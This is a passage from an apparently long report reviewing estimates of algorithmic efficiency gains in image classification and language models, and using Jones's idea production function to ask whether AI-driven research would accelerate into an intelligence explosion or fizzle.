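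Efficiency improved at different rates on other tasks. In English-to-French translation, the transformer needed 61 times less computation than a system from three years earlier, which means efficiency doubled every six months. Two months after a major match played by its Dota 2 program, OpenAI retrained the program to the same skill level with a fifth of the computation, though part of the original computation was needed because the video game changed during training. Hernandez and Brown warned that gains over such short intervals within one research group differ from the progress of a whole field.

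They also estimated the growth in effective compute by multiplying the growth in computation by the growth in algorithmic efficiency. Between 2012 and 2018, the computation used in the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold, and the efficiency of training a model to AlexNet's level of performance grew 25-fold. Together these gave an increase of about 7.5 million-fold, an estimate they called speculative. Moore's law, at a doubling every two years, accounts for only a factor of eight in the 300,000, and the rest came from buying more chips and running more of them at once.

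### Epoch AI

The next major estimate came from Epoch AI. Seven researchers, led by Jaime Sevilla, founded it in April 2022 to study when and how AI might change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* gives its first funding as $1.96 million from Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving remains its main funder, and Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

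Epoch AI works on several of the questions Yudkowsky raised, but it started from other sources. *Announcing Epoch* does not mention his report. It promises to apply "techniques from economics and statistics" to AI forecasting, and the earlier work it builds on includes a well-known forecast by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. One of Epoch's first advisers was Neil Thompson, who had helped to survey the 113 families of textbook algorithms. When Epoch later studied the returns on research, in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, it took its equation from the economist Charles Jones. It credited Cotra with the question of whether AI research would "foom" or "fizzle", although Yudkowsky had written of an intelligence fizzle in 2013. The clearest link to MIRI's programme is Grace's survey, which Epoch and OpenAI both cite in their studies of image classification. Hernandez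 and Brown also thank Grace for her help.

### A curve through 124 networks

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) collected the published ImageNet results of 124 networks without retraining any of them. They estimated the computation used to train each one from its design and length of training, or from the hours of chip time its makers reported. They left out later re-creations of old networks and any network whose design came from an automated search. They measured performance as the share of photographs for which a network's top-ranked label was correct.

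They then fitted a formula that treats this accuracy as the product of two factors, one limited by computation and the other by data:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × log(computation),

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × log(number of images).

The function σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1. The inputs C and D are multiples of what AlexNet used, so their logarithms are zero for AlexNet. The formula then gives 0.71 × 0.86, or 61 per cent, compared with an actual figure of about 63 per cent. For large C and D, it behaves much like the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models.

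The term with the year in it represents software progress. Each year adds 0.159 to C, and doubling the computation adds 0.154 × log 2, or 0.107. A year of better methods is therefore worth about one and a half doublings of computation, or one doubling every eight months. When Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to many random resamplings of their data, the doubling time averaged nine months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 25 months. The year term for data was too small to distinguish from zero, which suggests that better methods mostly saved computation rather than images.

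The interval is very wide. Over the seven years that Hernandez and Brown studied, efficiency would grow by a factor of about 650 if it doubled every nine months, 10 if it doubled every 25 months, and two million if it doubled every four months. Moore's law, which gives a factor of 11 over the same period, is just inside the interval. Erdil and Besiroglu also had too few networks from each year to test whether the pace had changed, so they assumed it was constant. Their result therefore cannot show whether progress was speeding up.

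### Dividing the credit

Erdil and Besiroglu wanted to split the gains between software and computation, but the credit each gets depends on which is added first. Suppose better software alone would raise accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent, more computation alone would raise it to 72, and both together would raise it to 76. If software is added first, it gets 10 points and computation gets 6. If computation is added first, it gets 12 points and software gets 4. They therefore used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing joint winnings, which averages the credit over all possible orders. Here that gives software 7 points and computation 9.

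| Comparison | Algorithms | Computation | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65 per cent | 35 per cent | none |
| AlexNet to ViT-H/14 | 44 per cent | 44 per cent | 12 per cent |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25 per cent | 50 per cent | 25 per cent |

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* attributes roughly 45 per cent of overall progress in image classification to algorithms, 45 per cent to computation and 10 per cent to data. Algorithms contributed more in the early years and computation more later.

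This result resembles Grace's earlier finding that software and hardware contribute about equally, but it uses a different comparison. Grace compared progress in algorithms with gains in computer speed. Here the share for computation also includes laboratories' spending on more computers, which grew much faster than chips improved. Software improved more than twice as fast as chips alone, on the central estimate.

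### Nine months or sixteen

Erdil and Besiroglu thought one reason OpenAI estimated slower progress than they did was its low accuracy target. By 2019 many laboratories could easily reach AlexNet's accuracy, and a target that modest misses the gains from designs that help only in large networks. In Hernandez and Brown's data, for example, VGG-11 needs 38 per cent more computation than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, so it is a step backwards by their measure, although it ends up more accurate.

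The same pattern appears on a small scale with a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten postcodes. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it in 2022 and cut its errors by more than half with modern training techniques, without more data or computation. But when he tried a miniature vision transformer, a design that does very well at large scale, it performed badly. Christiano drew the same distinction in computer chess, between software that is better in general and software that is better on big computers.

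A target set too high goes wrong in the opposite direction. In the fitted formula, no amount of computation lifts a 2012 method above about 86 per cent with ImageNet's 1.28 million images, because the data factor holds it there. At a target of 88 per cent the old method never arrives, and the saving becomes infinite. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how fast the required computation halves at different targets:

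| Target (first guess right) | Time for the required computation to halve |
|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 7.7 months |
| 70 per cent | 7.5 months |
| 80 per cent | 6.7 months |
| 84 per cent | 5.4 months |
| 88 per cent | 0.7 months |

These figures differ by a factor of more than ten, so the choice of target matters greatly near the top of the accuracy scale, but it probably explains little of the gap between the two studies. AlexNet's accuracy lies between the first two rows, where the halving time is still under eight months, compared with the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found at AlexNet's level. They also found almost the same doubling time, 17 months, at the level of ResNet-50, a much better network.

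Erdil and Besiroglu also suggested that old networks run better when rebuilt with modern software libraries, which would hide some of the progress. This can be only part of the explanation, because Hernandez and Brown counted operations, and a faster library lets a chip do more operations per second without changing how many a network needs. Faster libraries would matter for the networks whose computation Erdil and Besiroglu inferred from chip time. The simplest interpretation is that nine months and sixteen months are noisy estimates of the same quantity, since sixteen is well inside the interval around nine.

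### ImageNet as a yardstick

In the online discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, one of the researchers called ImageNet "just a bad benchmark". They had used it because nobody had tested the older networks on anything better. Some of the measured progress consists of fitting networks to the peculiarities of ImageNet. For example, training a network to withstand deliberately misleading images lowers its ImageNet score but helps it adapt to other kinds of picture. ImageNet's labels are also wrong for perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of the images, whereas the formula assumes that 100 per cent accuracy is attainable.

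Working on a benchmark is also easier than most research, because researchers can try an idea and see within days whether the score goes up. Partly for this reason, Cotra halved Hernandez and Brown's rate in her forecast of advanced AI. The researcher in the discussion agreed with making an adjustment but thought halving had no principled basis, and advised forecasters not to rely on a single figure such as one doubling a year.

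### What the estimates leave out

These two studies supply the figure for machine learning that Grace lacked. The compute needed to train an image classifier to a given level of performance fell at least about as fast as chips improved, and probably a good deal faster. The programme proposed in 2013 also needed a measure of the research effort behind such progress, which these studies don't provide. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula uses the year as a proxy for everything researchers did in it, including the experiments they ran and the computers they used.

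Readers disagreed about what the study implies. One argued that a ban on ever larger training runs would at most about double the time to advanced AI, because many small experiments would keep improving algorithms. Another replied that such comparisons "are not causal models of research", and that algorithms will stop improving once the supply of computation stops growing. Hanson had made nearly the same point to Grace. The study cannot settle the disagreement because, as one co-author explained, its formula assumes that computation and algorithms can replace each other, and too few laboratories had trained networks with an unusual mixture of the two for the data to test this. He added that methods made for large networks often do worse than older ones when scaled down.

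Both studies also leave out the amount of research work that went into image classification. Hernandez and Brown noted that private investment in AI start-ups had risen from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and thought this growth had probably been important in keeping up the pace of progress. They pointed to chip-making, where doubling the density of chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But investment in start-ups doesn't measure work on image classification. To estimate the returns on research in computer vision, Epoch AI later had to use the number of people publishing in the field as a stand-in for research effort.

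## Algorithmic progress in language models

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach of Epoch AI's image-classifier study to language models and produced the first large estimate of software progress in that field. Most of the researchers worked at Epoch AI, and several, including Neil Thompson, worked at MIT.

For "Algorithmic progress in language models", researchers collected more than 400 models from about 200 papers, tested 25 models themselves, and found enough detail to use 231. The models date from 2012 to 2023. The main analysis used at most three models from each paper so that a few papers would not dominate, which removed about 50 more. The models were tested on WikiText-2 and WikiText-103, two sets of Wikipedia articles, and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection made up largely of newspaper text. Researchers had reported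 losses on these texts for many years, so they allow comparisons over a longer period than newer benchmarks do.

The formula extends the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted in 2022. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, published in year Y, the loss is

L = (A / N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀)).

Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the yearly rates at which better methods shrink the two parts of the loss. If a is zero, later models get no more out of each parameter than earlier ones. Ho and colleagues left out the floor on the loss that Hoffmann and colleagues had included, because they could not estimate it reliably from their data. Including it hardly changed the result.

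The fitted values were 0.068 for α, 0.040 for β, 0.004 for a and 0.036 for b. The data needed for a given loss therefore halve every (β / b) × ln 2 years, or about nine months, while the number of parameters needed halves only about every 12 years. Computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so the two rates add, and the computation needed halves about every 8.7 months. The published median was 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3. At that median rate, the computation needed falls by a factor of 2.7 a year (interval 1.8 to 6.3), which later writers usually round to 3.

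The separate rates for parameters and data mean little, because neither a nor b differs reliably from zero, and resamplings of the data that raised one tended to lower the other. Only their combined effect was stable. Ho and colleagues also tried about 90 other versions of the formula. The ten that best predicted held-out results gave a median of 7.8 months, with a much wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

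Ho and colleagues then divided the credit for lower loss using Shapley values, the averaging method used in the study of image classifiers. Between a 2012 recurrent network (one that reads text a word at a time) and GPT-3, more parameters and data accounted for 81 per cent of the improvement and better algorithms for 19 per cent. Across all the pairs of models they compared, the share from better algorithms ranged from 5 to 40 per cent, against about 45 per cent in image classification. They thought this share had fallen mainly because spending on computation grew so quickly, and they found no sign that algorithmic progress had slowed.

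If the rate estimated in "Algorithmic progress in language models" held from 2014 to 2023, better methods had the same effect as using about 22,000 times as much computation. The computation that laboratories used grew about a million-fold over the same period. The paper called the 22,000-fold figure a naive extrapolation. Its data showed no saving as large as 10,000-fold, and it suggested that some recent methods might bring little or no benefit to small models.

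### Laboratories with different methods

The formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in any one year. Anson Ho, the first author, later conceded in an essay for Epoch AI that this is false. He credited the objection to Parker Whitfill, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

Suppose laboratory X scores 50 points with one unit of computation, and in the same year laboratory Y scores 60 with ten units. A researcher who assumes the two use equally good methods concludes that ten times the computation adds 10 points. If Y scores 65 a year later with the same ten units, its new methods appear to have cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. But if better methods had already accounted for 5 points of Y's original lead, ten times the computation adds only 5 points, and the later improvement cut the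 computation needed by a factor of ten.

The estimate of software progress is too low in this case, but too high if the laboratories with the most computation have the worst methods. According to Epoch AI, the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than the published one. Whitfill also found a bug in the code, which made little difference, but updated data widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64 times a year. The lower end is about the pace at which chips improve.

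### Gains that grow with scale

A yearly rate doesn't show which inventions produced the savings. To identify them, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, changed one component of a small modern transformer at a time and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss. The components included the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the network during training), the normalisation that keeps signals inside the network at a steady size, and the way the network encodes word order.

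Each change saved less than half the computation. A model with all of them was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other studies for better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. This brought the total to about 76 times, far short of 22,000.

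They found most of the missing progress when they trained transformers and LSTMs at several sizes. The transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss and 29-fold at a lower one. They extrapolated the curves and estimated an advantage of 77-fold at the amount of computation typical of 2017 and 352-fold at the amount typical of 2023.

An advantage that widens in this way means that the designs have different exponents in their scaling laws. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor falls as C^-0.08 for an old design and C^-0.10 for a new one, where C is computation. To match the new design at computation C, the old one needs computation proportional to C^(0.10/0.08) = C^1.25, so the ratio between the two is proportional to C^0.25. That ratio grows 1.8-fold with every tenfold increase in computation and 32-fold over a million-fold increase, without any further invention. If Gundlach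 and colleagues are right, the transformer is an exception to the pattern that Hestness and colleagues reported in 2017, when none of the changes they tried altered an exponent.

The better balance between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues found gave another 3.7-fold gain at the scale of 2023, and everything else gave 2.6-fold. Multiplied by the transformer's gain, these come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The transformer and the better balance account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. For someone training a model with only 10^16 operations, progress over the period might have been 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law gives in ten years.

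Gundlach and colleagues put the gap between their total and the earlier estimate at 6.5-fold. The gap is probably larger, because the earlier estimate of 22,000-fold starts in 2014 and theirs starts in 2012. At one halving every eight months, the saving over their eleven years would be about 93,000-fold, and the gap would be about 28-fold.

On their account, the rate of progress also depends on the baseline. A series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each using more computation than the last, would improve in efficiency by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM. Relative to an ordinary transformer, the series would show no growth, because its models are always twice as efficient. In chess, too, much of the progress over 25 years required new software and new hardware together.

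The extrapolation is the weak point. The largest networks in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI noted that an earlier version of the study projected results from below 10^18 operations to 10^23. Gundlach and colleagues also admitted that LSTMs might scale better if researchers spent as many years tuning them as they have spent tuning transformers. Scale-dependent methods do not easily explain why capabilities rose in 2025 without much growth in training computation.

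### Benchmarks in place of loss

Loss on Wikipedia articles is a poor guide to whether a model can write a program or solve a mathematics problem. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) replaced this measure with a single score for general capability, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They worked at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and DeepMind paid for the study.

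They assumed that a model's result on a benchmark is σ(s × (C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, s sets how quickly results rise with capability, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the study of image classifiers. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. They fitted this formula to 1,324 results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which put all the models on one scale, including models that had never been run on the same tests.

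Next they assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training computation F:

C = k × ln F + b.

Here k is the return on scale and b is the quality of the software. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb / k). Measuring k requires models of different sizes made with the same methods and data. There was enough information on only three families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed fell by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, each year.

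The result is very sensitive to k: the saving is a factor of 4 a year with LLaMA 2's value of 0.20, and a factor of 20 with LLaMA 3.1's value of 0.12. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 value but had no strong reason to drop it, and they gave an overall range of 1 to 50. When they tracked the models with the best software at each date, instead of the most capable models, the central figure was a factor of 9 a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

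The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, so the 0.3 units a year from software would be a little over half of the total. The estimate for software ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units, so its share could be anywhere from about a fifth to nine tenths.

### Catching up with older models

MIRI returned to the subject in December 2025, twelve years after it had commissioned Grace's survey. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Aaron Scher of its Technical Governance Team measured catch-up progress, the rate at which the computation needed to reach a level of ability falls after a model first reaches it. He used Epoch AI's estimates of training computation and the Intelligence Index, then an average of ten benchmarks, from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For every fifth point on the index, he drew a line through the models that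 had each reached it with less computation than any before.

The median line fell 16-fold a year. An average weighted towards the levels with more data fell 57-fold, which he rounded to 60. The individual lines fell by anywhere from about 2-fold a year at 50 points to 30,000-fold at 45.

Some of this spread comes from the data. The line for 45 points begins with xAI's Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later and apparently used much less computation, but methods could not have improved that much in a week. GPT-4 is the first model in the data at 5, 10, 15 and 20 points, although models trained with less computation had surely reached the lowest of these before it. In a more extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 appeared a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and about a fifth of the computation, which works out at a 244-million-fold saving a year.

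Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* study, objected in the comments that such scattered results made the method unreliable. He suspected that Grok 3 and LLaMA 3.1 405B were mainly responsible for them, because both had used a lot of computation for their ability. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44, and Shah withdrew that part of his criticism. He agreed that 3 times a year was too low for catch-up progress.

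Scher himself estimated 20 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200. He predicted that by 29 September 2026 someone would match the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with a twentieth of its training computation, and Shah predicted about a thirteenth. The deadline has passed, but Scher had warned that the mix of benchmarks in the index would change, which makes the forecasts hard to settle.

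### The estimates side by side

Newer results on pre-training loss agree with the lower estimates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, a factor of about 2.5 a year.

In the 2026 essay, Ho's best guess was that training software as a whole, including what laboratories do after pre-training, was improving 10-fold a year, though he held this estimate loosely. He also compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3. The two used about the same amount of training computation, but gpt-oss-20b did far better on the MMLU exam questions, which suggests a 2- to 5-fold improvement a year.

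| Estimate | Quantity measured | Period | Saving a year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Computation for a given pre-training loss | 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3; later 1.5 to 64 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training efficiency compared with an LSTM, at the largest scale | 2012–2023 | 2.1 times | Extrapolated from small experiments |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Training time to match GPT-2's loss | 2019–2026 | 2.5 times | None given |
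| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | Computation for a given capability score, most capable models | To late 2025 | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| The same study | The same, models with the best software | To late 2025 | 9 times | 3 to 40 |
| Scher | Least computation for a given benchmark score | 2023–2025 | 16 times (median) or 57 (weighted average) | Own judgement 20, from 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI | All training software, including post-training | Recent years | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

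Estimates of annual progress range from 2 to 3 times when based on loss, and from 6 to 57 times when based on benchmarks. The studies also cover different periods, so some of the gap could be a real acceleration, but most of it is probably due to differences in what each study counts as software.

### What counts as software

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart. If algorithmic efficiency had improved tenfold each year, the later model's methods would be about a million times as efficient. Ho found that hard to believe of two networks with such similar designs, and suggested that better data and scale-dependent methods explained much of the difference.

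Millidge (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of the gains came from better data. Laboratories used to train models on barely filtered web pages. They now use heavily processed text, much of it written by other models, and choose it to suit the tasks they want a model to do well. They can also train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability with about 3 per cent of the training computation.

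Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this experimentally. They compared the effects of updating the design and training recipe and updating the training text. The design and recipe went from those of GPT-2, released in 2019, to those of the open model OLMo-2. The old text was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended. The new text was UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection whose makers trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model. Better text accounted for most of the gain, but Patel and Han called it naive to conclude that work on the models had mattered much less.

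The 2024 study could not settle the question because its formula does not distinguish better data from better use of data. Its fit attributed most of the efficiency gain to data, but Epoch AI reports that small changes in the fitting procedure could reverse this result. Gundlach and colleagues thought most historical web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, which would limit the gain from data to less than Millidge's argument requires. Loss is also a poor measure of data quality because it depends on the test text. A model trained on worked solutions to mathematics problems may be much better at mathematics but no better at predicting Wikipedia text.

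Measures based on loss do not capture improvements made after pre-training. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip and AI industries, claims that OpenAI built its flagship models o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single pre-trained model, GPT-4o. If that is right, a study of pre-training would show none of OpenAI's progress over 18 months. One estimate is that the early gain from reasoning models on science and mathematics tests was equivalent to using about ten times as much computation in pre-training. Nobody has measured a trend for post-training as a whole, because laboratories publish too little about the computation it takes.

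Measures based on benchmarks do pick up these gains, but they also mix in other things, such as savings in training that are partly offset by higher running costs. Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, did better on the benchmarks, and took about one-eleventh as much computation to train. But it wrote about seven times as many tokens in answer to the same questions, and at Scher's rough prices it cost about 11 times as much to run through the index.

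Tool use causes a similar problem. Recent indices give a lot of weight to tasks in which a model operates other software, and hardly anyone trained models for that in 2023. Part of the apparent gain in efficiency therefore comes from a change in what laboratories were trying to achieve.

Reproducing an old ability with less computation is also different from reaching a new one. Suppose a laboratory spends 10^26 operations training the best model in the world, and a year later a competitor uses that model's outputs to train an equally able one with 5 × 10^24. Catch-up progress, the reduction in computation needed to match an existing model, is then 20-fold. But the first laboratory can't use this method to go further, because no better model exists for it to learn from. Catch-up progress indicates how quickly a dangerous ability might spread to developers with less computation. Forecasting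 an intelligence explosion instead requires knowing how much better the best model becomes when computation stays fixed and only the methods improve.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cautions against trusting estimates just because they agree. The 2024 study's estimate of 3 times a year, a guess of about 4 times by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a separate estimate of 3 times based on the falling price of answers appear to confirm one another independently. But the paper attributes the fall in prices mostly to distillation and considers the figures for training misleading for other reasons.

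### How the error spreads

Training software has probably become several times more efficient each year at laboratories that train at the largest scale. Three rather different methods give an improvement of 2 to 3 times a year on pre-training loss. For training software as a whole, the plausible range is about 2 to 50 times a year.

This matters for Yudkowsky's question because r, the returns to research effort, depends on how fast efficiency grows. Cunningham and colleagues show that when efficiency and effort both grow steadily, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If effort triples each year, a saving of 3 times a year gives an r of exactly 1, the threshold for self-feeding acceleration in the simplest model. A saving of 2.1 times gives ln 2.1 / ln 3, or 0.68, and a saving of 10 times gives 2.1. Even with perfect knowledge of effort growth, the result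 would be a fizzle or an explosion depending on which row of the table was used. Several estimates of r start from the 2024 figure of 3 times a year, so any error in that figure affects them too.

A better measurement of the rate would remove only part of the uncertainty. If much of the measured progress came from giving a few good designs more computation, then a calculation of r wrongly attributes gains from larger training runs to researchers. Epoch AI argues that essentially every existing model of a software intelligence explosion makes this mistake. Raising the rate from 3 to 10 makes an explosion look more likely, but allowing for scale makes it look less likely, and Ho thought that on balance an explosion was less likely than he had previously believed. He left open the possibility that automated researchers could make rapid progress through better data, which may depend less on scale.

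AI companies have much of the information that would narrow the range of estimates. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside these companies among the biggest unknowns. They also ask the companies to publish how much computation was used to train their models since 2024. Outside estimates of this are uncertain.

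## Returns to research effort in chess engines and other software

The studies of image classifiers and language models give rates of progress without the research effort behind them. In 2013 Yudkowsky suggested accounting for that effort in chess, using a model in which programs improve with computing resources and the cumulative time engineers spend on the algorithms, rather than simply with the passing years. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) came close to this for Stockfish, the open-source chess program, using an equation that economists had developed to explain economic growth.

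### The idea production function

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected to a prediction of the growth models of his day. In those models, doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the rate at which technology improves. Industrial countries had multiplied their researchers over the previous decades, and growth had not sped up to match. Jones proposed a modified model, whose central equation economists now usually write as

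(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ.

A is the level of technology, for example the efficiency of a program, so the left-hand side is A's proportional growth rate. I is the amount of research under way at that moment, and θ is a constant.

The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas are to find as technology advances. If β is 0.5 and a program becomes four times as efficient, the same research effort improves it half as fast as before. If β is zero, new ideas don't get harder to find.

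The exponent λ describes how the pace of progress changes when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many, because researchers duplicate one another's work, an effect economists call stepping on toes. The older models that Jones criticised correspond to β = 0 and λ = 1.

The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research effort. When λ is 1, each unit of research raises A^β by a fixed amount, so after enough research A is proportional to cumulative research raised to the power r, which here equals 1/β. Doubling cumulative research then doubles A r times. Yudkowsky wanted every position stated in this form, as a growth curve from cumulative investment to output.

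If research effort grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at r times that rate. With r = 0.3 and effort growing by 5 per cent a year, technology improves by 1.5 per cent a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, progress keeps slowing. This is why Jones concluded that long-run growth depends on population growth.

### Why the threshold is at r = 1

Epoch AI used the equation to ask what would happen if AI systems did all the research on AI software and the stock of computers stayed the same. Let c be that stock, and let A be the amount of research that the software gets out of each unit of computation. Research effort is then I = cA, and the equation becomes

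(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β).

Everything on the right except A is constant. Each time A doubles, the same computers do twice as much research, which multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ. Further progress also becomes harder, which divides the pace by 2^β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1.

With λ = 1, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/r). This factor is about 0.87 for r = 0.83 and about 1.22 for r = 1.4. The table shows how long successive doublings take if the first takes a year.

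| | r = 0.83 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 1.15 years | 1 year | 0.82 years |
| Fifth doubling | 1.76 years | 1 year | 0.45 years |
| Tenth doubling | 3.6 years | 1 year | 0.17 years |
| First ten doublings together | 20.6 years | 10 years | 4.8 years |

In the right-hand column, the infinite series of doublings would take 5.6 years. This is the same hyperbolic growth as in Yudkowsky's chip-designer example, and physical limits would end it in the same way.

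Growth with r below 1 is called a fizzle, but in Jones's equation progress slows without ever stopping, whereas in the fizzle Yudkowsky described, reinvested gains converge on a ceiling. With r = 0.83 and λ = 1, efficiency eventually grows roughly as the fifth power of time, and a program would become a thousand times as efficient in about 20 years.

The value of r determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, but λ also affects how strongly. If λ were 0.39 and r still 0.83, each doubling would multiply the growth rate by about 0.94 instead of 0.87.

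The threshold of 1 depends on hardware staying fixed. Erdil and colleagues also describe an economy in which capital, such as computers, does the research, and part of output goes into more capital. Growth is then hyperbolic if r + α is above 1, where α measures how strongly output responds to extra capital. If α is a third, an r above two thirds is enough. Explosive growth therefore requires higher returns when it comes from software alone than when output can also be invested in hardware.

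### Moore's law

Yudkowsky listed Intel's processors as a case in which output grew faster than the effort put into it. In a footnote, he cites the researcher Carl Shulman's remark that Intel does not employ 343 million people.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured research productivity, which they defined as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. For chips the growth rate has been steady, at about 35 per cent a year according to the American Economic Association's *A dearth of ideas* (2020). Maintaining that rate now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, the increase Hernandez and Brown had quoted, so each researcher contributes about an eighteenth as much. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), reporting on an earlier draft, gave the decline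 as about 6.8 per cent a year. Bloom and his colleagues found research productivity falling everywhere they looked, in industries, products and individual firms.

The figures for chips support the possibility of an intelligence explosion, although the finding that ideas are getting harder to find sounds like evidence against one. If research effort grew by 6.8 per cent a year and chip density by 35 per cent, the number of researchers doubled about every ten years and density every two. That makes r, the number of times density doubles for each doubling of research effort, about 5.

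The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on the research made a similar point. It counted 25 doublings of chip density since the early 1970s, a more than 30-million-fold increase, and saw no reason for surprise if the next doubling took 25 times as many researchers as the first. It argued that exponential growth need not be the baseline just because economists find it easy to write down.

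An r of about 5 can also be applied to Yudkowsky's example of researchers who run on the chips they design. He assumed that each doubling takes the same amount of work, so his series of doublings ended after 36 months. With λ = 1 and r = 5.1, each doubling is about 14 per cent harder than the last. The doublings take 18 months, then 10.3, then 5.9, and the series ends after 42 months. The growing difficulty that Bloom and his co-workers documented delays the end by only six months.

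This calculation treats research as the only input, but new chips also need factories, which would not run faster just because chip designers worked faster. The calculation also needs a reliable count of researchers. According to Erdil and colleagues, critics had objected that reasonable changes in how researchers are counted alter the findings of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, especially for Moore's law.

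Yudkowsky had also suggested that Intel, which publishes its plans years ahead, might adjust its research budget to keep to the expected schedule even if the underlying problems became harder or easier at an irregular rate. He did not know how to check this. If he was right, the ratio of the two growth rates is still a fair estimate of r, because a company that holds progress constant has to raise its effort just fast enough to offset the difficulty. But such a record isn't enough to estimate β and λ separately.

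### The American economy

For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues measured technology by total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. It grew by an average of 1.41 per cent a year in the United States between 1948 and 2014, while research inputs grew by 5.15 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues used a slightly different calculation and got about 0.32.

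These figures contradict Yudkowsky's argument that a difficulty curve steep enough to prevent an explosion would also have kept human engineers from making exponential progress. An r of 0.3 is far too low for software to accelerate itself on fixed hardware, yet American productivity grew roughly exponentially because the number of researchers did too.

Erdil and colleagues re-estimated r from the same data. They modified Jones's equation to allow for random variation and found the values of β and λ that made the observed record most probable. The best fit was β = 5.42, λ = 1.33 and r = 0.25. The standard errors were about 2.5 for β and about 0.8 for λ, so neither estimate is reliable by itself.

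Their more important finding was that the data barely show any effect of research on productivity. They refitted the model to 100 random resamplings of the record, and in six of them λ came out negative, meaning that more research slowed progress down. A formal test could not rule out that λ was zero. Research and productivity both rose steadily for 66 years, with a correlation of 0.974, which leaves the equivalent of about three independent observations for separating β from λ. Leaving out the resamplings with negative λ gives a median r of 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, but only readers who already believe that research drives productivity have reason to accept that estimate.

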